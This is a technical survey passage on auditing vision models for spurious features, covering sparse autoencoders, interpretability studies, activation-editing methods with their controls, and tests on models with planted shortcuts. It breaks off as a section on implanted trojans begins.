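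The test on new photographs is essential, because a language model can find something in common between almost any five pictures. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The names in their examples were fairly plain, such as "branches" and "water". In a small survey, 16 people did the same task for these two directions. The language model scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 photographs, the language model's scores and the people's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is weak support for using the automatic score in place of human judgement.

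A low score is also ambiguous, because the direction may track something simple that the captions left out or the language model missed.

### What the directions in CLIP and DINOv2 look like

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 and compared the directions by eye. One CLIP direction was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another was active on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

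They then looked for the closest equivalents in DINOv2. One direction was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. This shows why a direction's name needs testing on images the auditor didn't choose. The closest equivalent of the crash direction was not reliably active on all the crash pictures. Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP abstract and cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks.

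That explanation is plausible, since captions often mention countries and accidents. But the evidence is a few examples from one SAE per model. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination of directions, or its SAE might have missed the right one. A linear probe trained on labelled pictures of Brazil and other countries would better test whether DINOv2 lacks this information. The pictures also show only that CLIP has the feature, so Stevens and colleagues suppressed some directions to test whether the model uses them.

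### Can people understand the directions?

Researchers used to test how well people understood a neuron with a multiple-choice task. Participants saw images that activated the neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues exposed a flaw in this design by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have reduced participants to guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, perhaps by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating ones. In the original test, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but subtracting the scores from the modified test puts the transformer ahead.

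They therefore designed two tasks without multiple choice and used them on six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from captions.

For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the patches of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with *k* = 38. They also trained a linear classifier on the frozen model. For each of 559 photographs from different broad classes, they selected the three directions that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, excluding directions that were active on more than 10% of patches.

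Participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the strongest spot. In the other task, they described the direction in their own words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the active regions, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median for each model.

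| Model | Clicks | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2, base size | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3, base size | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP, base size | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP, base size | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
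| Chance | 50 | 0.19 | | |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised model of the same size on clicks, fit and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they found its directions hardest to locate and agreed on them least. An auditor's confidence that they understand a direction is therefore not good evidence that its name is correct.

The comparison may favour the supervised models somewhat, because Colin and colleagues used ImageNet to train the SAEs, train the classifier and choose the directions. Models trained to predict labels may have directions that match ImageNet's categories unusually well.

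Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance. None of the six correlations between interpretability and either ImageNet accuracy or performance at dividing images into labelled regions was statistically significant, but all were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. A real trade-off between interpretability and performance could easily produce these results.

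They found a much stronger relationship with how concentrated the activations were. They measured this for a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels as

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1),

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if only one pixel is active. Its average had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores across the six models. This is worrying for anyone looking for spurious backgrounds, because a direction for water or forest would often be active over much of the picture, and such directions seem to be the hardest to understand.

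### Do the automatic quality scores agree?

Few auditors can recruit hundreds of participants, so researchers usually judge SAEs by automatic scores. The most common is reconstruction, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Another is monosemanticity, which measures the similarity among the images that activate a direction. Chiaburu and colleagues compared these and other measures with their naming score across 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three vision models and three image collections.

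One of the types was a matching-pursuit SAE, which adds directions one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. The averages of the nine published results for each type are below.

| Type of SAE | Directions active | Reconstruction | Monosemanticity | Naming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
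| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The three types of SAE score almost the same on reconstruction. Matching pursuit ranks last on monosemanticity but first on the naming score. An auditor could therefore make almost any of these SAEs look good by choosing the right measure.

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the established measures don't correlate with each other or with the naming score. This is slightly too strong, since three pairs of measures had correlations above 0.6 or below −0.6. Two of those three correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active directions had more overlap between the directions in their dictionaries, although in theory an SAE should have both few active directions and little overlap.

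These SAEs may also represent the method poorly. An SAE with half its directions active is not very sparse, whereas Colin and colleagues allowed only 38 active directions out of 7,680, or 0.5%, in their larger SAEs. The published overlap figures are also odd, because all six basic SAEs for two of the vision models have an overlap of exactly 0.2111, despite using different models and photographs. Separately trained SAEs would be unlikely to have the same overlap to four decimal places unless their directions had stayed very close to the same random starting point. If that happened, the basic SAEs' average naming score of 0.26 came from directions that had learned very little.

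### Comparing directions with labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs against concepts that people had already labelled. They used bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, and everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. This test requires a list of concepts made in advance, but only to assess the SAE. If the SAE can recover labelled concepts without having seen the labels, we have more reason to trust the directions that match no label.

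They counted a direction as active on an image if its score was above zero, and compared the active images with those that had a given label. Because SAEs can split a concept across several directions, they also searched for groups of up to three. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One direction is active on half of them, another is active on the other half, and neither is active on any other image. Each direction alone has an F1 score of 0.67, but the pair has a score of 1. The groups matched the labels better than single directions did for every type of SAE they tried.

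A match may still reflect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a background. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled attribute, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. They then measured whether the matching directions switched on or off as they should:

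score = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in activity for directions that match the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that the edit removed. If the "spotted" directions switch on in 40% of pairs and the "solid" ones switch off in 30%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

The control was an SAE with random weights, which went through the same tests. It scored close to zero on the edited pairs and matched the labels clearly less well than trained SAEs did. Trained and random SAEs had nearly the same monosemanticity scores, and the random one scored higher on a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images.

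The edited pairs also showed a drawback of large dictionaries. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matches with the labels improved until the dictionary reached 2,048 directions, while the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Coincidental matches are more likely in a larger dictionary, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the random SAE's result, but the two scores still diverged. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Linear probes trained on the same representations matched the labels much better than any of the SAEs did, so an SAE's failure to find a direction for a feature is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

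### SAEs with random directions

An SAE with entirely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with harder baselines, mostly on language models. The first tests used artificial data, so the true features were known. Each list of 100 activations was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, and the SAEs' dictionaries also had exactly 3,200 entries.

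When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. If this also happens in vision models, SAEs will tend to miss rare shortcuts, such as the adhesive patches in a few skin photographs.

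They then trained SAEs on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. A second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values.

Korznikov and colleagues report in their summary that the restricted SAEs matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on naming and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The closest matches come mainly from the version whose directions could move. With fixed directions, one type of SAE reproduced 58% of the variation, compared with 85% after full training. Another type scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 with full training.

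A cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for learning. Such a direction can be written as 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it, so training can determine 36% of its squared length. The encoder was also free to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a high naming score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own directions, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

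Korznikov and colleagues show random and trained SAE features from CLIP side by side, but their scores come from language models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports some scores for vision. On one layer of SigLIP, SAEs with fixed random directions left 14.0% of the variation unexplained, compared with 9.6% for fully trained ones. So good reconstruction is weak evidence of learned directions in vision too, although the random SAEs used 929 active directions per patch, compared with 223 for the trained ones.

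Li also tested whether the directions depend on the SAE's own random starting point. He trained five SAEs on the same layer and paired each direction with its closest counterpart in another SAE. He then removed one direction's contribution from every patch and recorded the change in the vision model's final output, δ. Removing its counterpart gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

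with both sums taken over the same new images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size would just pass.

In three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, but this control is not very demanding. At the layer where the directions are removed, the same measure can't fall to 0.25 unless the two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, and a random direction will almost never be that close. The 12% result is more informative because it shows that, in that setting, removing a direction usually had a different effect from removing its closest counterpart. An auditor who reports a result for one SAE should therefore repeat it with another.

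### SAEs trained on untrained models

These controls all use a trained vision model, so none of them shows that training produced a feature. An untrained baseline requires training the SAE normally, but on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

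Researchers replaced the trained weights of text models with random ones of the same average size and spread, trained TopK SAEs on the activations, and had a language model name 100 directions from each SAE. The language model then used each name to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the direction. For the larger models, the scores for trained and random weights were often similar. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance. The names for the random models therefore reflected something real that seems to have come from the text rather than from training.

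The directions themselves did differ. Those in the random models were usually active on only one or a few words, while those in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. The naming score doesn't reflect this difference because a name like "the word 'river'" is as easy to test as a more abstract one.

The result doesn't hold for every model, even outside vision. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random weights in the smaller Pythia models, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on an untrained vision model. The result could well be similar, since Hermann and Lampinen's probes decoded colour perfectly from networks with random weights. An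 SAE on such a network might have directions for blue or green regions that an auditor could easily label "water" or "forest".

For Waterbirds, an auditor could train the same kind of SAE on the finished ResNet-50 and on the two probe baselines, the ImageNet model and a copy with random weights. The auditor would then find the direction in each SAE that best matches the background labels and compare the three directions on new images.

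## Editing activations to test whether a feature is used

Suppose an auditor has used a probe or an SAE to find a direction for "water in the background" in one layer's activations. The layer contains the feature, but the model's output may not depend on it. To test this, the auditor can run an image through the model up to that layer, change the activations along the direction, and let the remaining layers compute the output. If the output changes much more than it does after comparable control edits, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

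### Four operations

Let *r* be the layer's activations for an image. The rest of the network uses them to compute *S*(*r*), the score for one label. The feature's direction *v* has length 1, and *s* is the same layer's activations for a second image. The last column gives the change in the score when the rest of the network is a linear readout with weights *w*.

| Operation | Formula | Change in the score |
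|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ∇*S*(*r*)·*v* | *w·v* per unit of movement |
| Removal | *r*′ = *r* − (*v·r*)*v* | −(*v·r*)(*w·v*) |
| Addition | *r*′ = *r* + *tv* | *t*(*w·v*) |
| Swap of all activations | *r*′ = *s* | *w*·(*s* − *r*) |
| Swap along *v* only | *r*′ = *r* + (*v·s* − *v·r*)*v* | (*v·s* − *v·r*)(*w·v*) |

Removal sets the component along *v* to zero, which may be far from its usual value. A gentler version sets the component to its average over many images, *m*, so that *r*′ = *r* − (*v·r* − *m*)*v*.

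Researchers call swapping activations between runs "activation patching" or an "interchange intervention", and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor runs two inputs that differ in one respect, saves the activations from both, and reruns one input with a single activation copied from the other. Testing each layer and position requires a separate run, so a thorough search of a large model takes a lot of compute.

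*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped activations in a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. Copying an activation for the rectangle into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the square's activation from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1. Since the square was in both images, its activation must by then have included information about the rest of the scene. Copying a whole activation transfers all the information in it, so an auditor testing a particular feature should swap only along *v*.

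### Sensitivity along a concept direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a sensitivity test called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the user trains a probe to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures, which gives a direction *v* for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which ∇*S*(*r*)·*v* is positive, meaning that moving the activations slightly along *v* would raise the zebra score.

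Even a random set of pictures gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and test whether the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used image networks, they found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and "female" for aprons. Dots also had a high score for zebras in one layer, but that score was not statistically significant.

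The TCAV paper describes networks trained on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. Testing these networks on pictures without captions gave a rough measure of how much each one relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure for the two classes reported, cabs and cucumbers.

The significance test is easy to pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.3, an average score of 0.54 would pass. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, so repetition can't correct a flaw in them. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one. In the last representation of a ResNet-50, the gradient is *w* for every image, so any single direction *v* scores exactly 0 or 1 (unless *w·v* is zero). The size of the derivative is more informative there, and editing the activations is better still, because a derivative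 describes only very small movements.

### A removal in two dimensions

In the toy version of Waterbirds, *r* = (*b*, *g*), where *b* stands for the bird and *g* for the background, and the readout's weights are *w* = (1, 3).

For a waterbird on land, *r* = (1, −1) and the score is −2, so the readout wrongly outputs "landbird". The background direction is *v* = (0, 1), which gives *v·r* = −1 and *w·v* = 3. Removing it gives

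*r*′ = (1, −1) − (−1)(0, 1) = (1, 0).

The score rises by −(−1)(3) = 3, from −2 to 1, so the label changes to "waterbird". The original mistake therefore depended on the background.

### Controls

The simplest control moves the activations the same distance as the edit does, but in a random direction. When the edit removes a feature, that distance is |*v·r*|. Projecting out a random direction is usually too weak a control, because activations tend to vary little along it.

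A random direction is a weak control, even at equal length. In a layer with 2,048 activations, its cosine similarity with the readout's weights is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.022. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 would have about nine times the effect, and many directions learned from real images might have a cosine that large. A stricter control uses the direction for an unrelated feature that the model also represents, such as whether the bird is facing left. If moving along that direction flips as many labels as moving along the background direction, the effect is not specific to backgrounds.

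A random control can also match more properties of the original edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing whole blocks of layers from an image network with making random changes of the same size in the same place. One version of the control flips signs at random but keeps the size of the change in each channel.

For a swap, the auditor can copy the activation from a different image that shares the feature but little else. If the effect remains, some other detail of the original image is unlikely to explain it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check in a study of counting, using unrelated images with the same topic and counts.

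The auditor should also check that the edit leaves the model's other abilities intact. For example, after the auditor removes the background direction from a Waterbirds model, the model should still tell waterbirds from landbirds on a plain grey background.

### Edits along SAE directions

Stevens and colleagues tested their SAE directions by suppressing them and running the rest of the model. They trained a linear readout on frozen CLIP to recognise 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" direction for a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

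These changes make sense, but Stevens and colleagues present them as selected examples, without reporting a success rate or comparing them with random edits. A similar species is often the classifier's second choice, so an unrelated edit could sometimes cause the same switch.

They also trained a readout on DINOv2 to label each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" direction in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. The lack of change elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems if the direction was inactive in those patches, because suppressing it there would have no effect. *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for their code, describes how to measure results for each class before and after suppression, which would be more informative than examples.

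### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports numerical results and includes a random comparison. The researchers, at Yonsei University, describe each layer of a vision transformer by its SAE directions. To estimate a direction's importance, they subtract its median activation over the dataset from its activation, then multiply the difference by the gradient of the class score. They choose the *k* most important directions in the final layer, then the *k* directions in the preceding layer that most affect those, and repeat this back to the first layer. They call the resulting set a circuit, *C*.

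To remove a direction, they replace its activation with its median. If *m*(*C*) is the class score with only the circuit intact, *m*(∅) the score with nothing intact and *m*(*G*) the score of the full model, then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)).

They tested a supervised vision transformer on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over different values of *k*.

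| Measure | Chosen directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Score kept when only these directions remain (faithfulness) | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| Score lost when these directions are removed | 99.6% | 78.1% |
| Fall in later directions' activations after removing earlier ones | 54.5% | 35.6% |

The loss of 99.6% looks decisive until one sees that removing random directions costs 78.1%. The faithfulness results separate the two much better.

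The researchers then looked at seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features, such as the graffiti often found on freight cars. For each class, they found the spurious direction in the circuit for a single image and removed it. They measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917, so removing one direction per class achieved about 80% of that method's gain.

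This is good evidence that the model had been using these features, but weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown shortcut, because the researchers knew what to look for and picked out the spurious directions by eye.

### Contribution decomposition

A direction can be very active without affecting the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore look for patterns in channels' contributions to the output rather than in their activations. They apply integrated gradients to an internal layer of a ResNet-50 and sum the results over positions, which gives each channel one contribution per image. They then use a sparse autoencoder on the contributions from 50,000 ImageNet images to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

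For the "black widow" class, Melander and colleagues took the two groups most correlated with the label and removed the most heavily weighted channels, 2% of the total. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise only black widows. Across ImageNet's classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to eliminate a class when they chose channels by contribution than by activation. Removal worked less well in a vision transformer than in the ResNet-50.

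The other classes are a good control, since general damage would have affected them too. However, the researchers used the same set of images to choose the channels and to test their removal, which may exaggerate the effect. The result also links the channels to a label rather than to a property of images. The black widow channels might respond to the spider's body or to its web, and finding out which would take a separate test.

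### When two features share a direction

The auditor could estimate the background direction by subtracting the average representation of the land images from that of the water images. In the Waterbirds training mix, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the difference also includes the bird type. In the toy example, the difference scaled to length 1 is about (0.64, 0.77). The table compares the scores after removing this direction, rounded to (0.6, 0.8), with the scores after removing the true background direction.

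| Image | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Landbird on land | −4 | −1 | 0.2 |

Removing the true direction makes all four labels correct, while removing the tilted one makes all four wrong. An auditor who removed the tilted direction and tested only waterbirds on water would see the label flip and might conclude that the bird alone wasn't enough for a correct answer. The check on grey backgrounds would expose the mistake, because a waterbird on grey scores 1 before the tilted removal and −0.8 after it.

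As with any probe, the best remedy is to use images in which the two features are unrelated. In the toy example, this gives exactly (0, 1). Sorting new images by how far they lie along the direction also helps. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, so the direction apparently included clothing. For closely related features, such as brown and black hair, they trained the probe to separate one from the other instead of from random pictures.

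Without balanced images, one option is a method that takes both features into account when removing one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tests a projection of this kind on 10,000 photographs of faces, chosen so that smiling and wearing glasses went together 90% of the time. Removing smiling preserved the parts of the image that help to detect glasses. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the directions for both features together. On Waterbirds images with a 90% correlation, Grad-CAM maps suggested that a readout retrained after this removal no longer relied on the background, whereas readouts retrained after other removal methods still did. But the maps cover only 12 images per method, and a count of flipped labels would be more convincing.

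### Activations the network never produces

An edit can also make a model's output depend on a feature that has no effect on real images. Suppose the toy model's score is *b* + 5 × max(0, *g* − 2). On real images *g* is always −1 or +1, so the second term is always zero and the background has no effect. If an auditor adds 4 to *g* for a landbird on land, *g* becomes 3 and the second term becomes 5. The score then rises from −1 to 4, and the label changes to "waterbird".

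*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the network's natural range. This is often harmless, but it can activate hidden pathways that produce the result the auditor expected.

Measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones may not reveal the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in language models and tried to detect the edits that used them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on one task and no more than 0.62 on any. Checking whether individual units in later layers were active outside their usual range scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units outside that range. The problem can also occur in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8%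 of successful edits depended on such out-of-range activity, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one method on one task.

An effect that appears only when *t* is large is a warning sign. The auditor can plot the change in the output against *t* and rely only on the part within the range that real images cover. Removing a feature requires the same check. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average as different doses, some of them outside the natural range. Swapping along *v* uses a value from a real image, but that value may never occur with the other activations in real images.

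### When later layers compensate

The opposite error is to conclude from an unchanged score that the model doesn't use the feature. Suppose a network has two copies of the background feature, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and its score is *b* + 3 × max(*g*₁, *g*₂). For a waterbird on water, setting either copy to zero leaves the score at 4, but setting both to zero lowers it to 1.

Later layers may also recompute a feature from activations that the auditor didn't edit. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped activations along a single direction representing depth (distance from the camera) in a vision transformer. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. An auditor who edited only layer 1 would probably have concluded that the direction had little effect.

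*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after removing single components from language models, but it was partial and varied widely. The MambaVision study also found compensation in an image network, and its controls showed that it depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the change.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposing components are already active in the unedited model, so not all of this is a reaction to damage. If one component adds 3 to a score and a later one always subtracts half of that, removing the first lowers the score by only 1.5. That is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know how much the final output depends on the first component.

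To look for a second copy of the background information, the auditor can train a new probe on the edited activations and another on a later layer's activations after the edit. If either probe can still decode the background, the auditor should also remove the directions it uses, in every patch and at several layers at once, and match the control edits to this larger edit.

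## Checking the audit on models with planted features

An auditor rarely finds out whether the conclusion of a real audit was right. Controls can rule out particular errors, but they don't show how often a method finds the features a model relies on, or how often it reports features the model ignores. Measuring these rates requires models whose features are already known. Waterbirds models are one example, since the dataset's makers decided which background would go with which bird. But anyone who audits a Waterbirds model already suspects the background, so finding it is weak evidence that a method could find an unknown shortcut.

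### Building a test with a known answer

Suppose the test uses X-rays of hands, and the planted feature is a hospital tag in the corner.

1. Add the tag to the training images of one class, such as young children, and to no others.
2. Train some models on these images and some on the original images.
3. Take test images that a model assigns to other classes, add the tag, and count how many the model now assigns to the tagged class.
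4. Give both kinds of model to auditors who don't know which is which or what the planted feature is.
5. Count the hits, where the auditor names the planted feature, and the false alarms, where the auditor reports a shortcut in a clean model.

The third step is necessary because a network can fail to use a feature that predicts the label perfectly, as Hermann and Lampinen found with shape and colour. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call the share of images that change class the spurious score. If the tag moves 900 of 1,000 images into the tagged class, the score is 0.9. They count a model as relying on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as normal only if the score is below 0.1 for every class and every feature they planted.

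The clean models matter as much as the altered ones. In this invented example, two auditing methods each examine ten models of each kind.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on models with a planted shortcut | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms on clean models | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct warnings if 10 of 100 real models have a shortcut | 9 of 81 (11%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Method A catches more of the altered models than method B, but it flags unaltered models almost as often as altered ones. In the last row, 72 of its 81 warnings are false. The test is still small, with ten models of each kind. If method B had assigned its seven warnings to the 20 models at random, six or more would have landed on altered models about 3% of the time.

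### Shortcuts the auditor does not suspect

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted a shortcut in a bird-versus-dog classifier by putting every training bird on a sky background and every training dog in a bamboo forest. The network then labeled pictures of empty sky "bird" and pictures of empty forest "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

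The researchers tried 15 attribution methods and compared the maps with two versions of the correct answer, using an image similarity score where 1 means identical. The first version gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second version weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without an animal, and every method scored at least 0.78. The researchers concluded that the maps do reveal the background. The second comparison is lenient, though, because each method's own output helps determine the correct answer. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored 0.075 on the first comparison but 0.98 on the second.

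Even when an attribution map shows the planted feature, it may not help the person reading it. In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they would be to recommend selling the model, from 1 to 5. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one with a planted shortcut. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

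Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They then tested four attribution methods, the concept test TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted the tag, but they also did so for models that didn't use it. The table shows how closely the maps matched a map that highlights only the tag.

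| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, gradient maps matched the tag better for the model that ignored it. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every row, including both rows where the tag doesn't matter. This fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

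An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on untagged images. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so an auditor would have seen little difference. It was 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which the researchers count as weak by their rule of thumb. They still conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut. They are probably right, because an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and the maps of two clean models trained separately might differ just as much.

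TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. Ranking training images helped only if the auditor chose a test image that contained the signal. The blur was hard to detect with attribution maps or TCAV, even for someone who knew about it.

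They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives their median ratings, where 5 means they would definitely recommend the model.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
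|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the shortcut model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating by a point, but only to 3, which means people were undecided. The ratings don't show whether anyone had identified the shortcut.

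*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a single measure for comparing all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to use a different measure for each type. Even if a method's explanations differ measurably between clean and altered models, a person looking at one model still has to recognise what is wrong with it.

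### Naming an implanted trojan

A stricter test is whether people can name the planted feature. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is an association between a trigger in the image and a wrong label chosen in advance.

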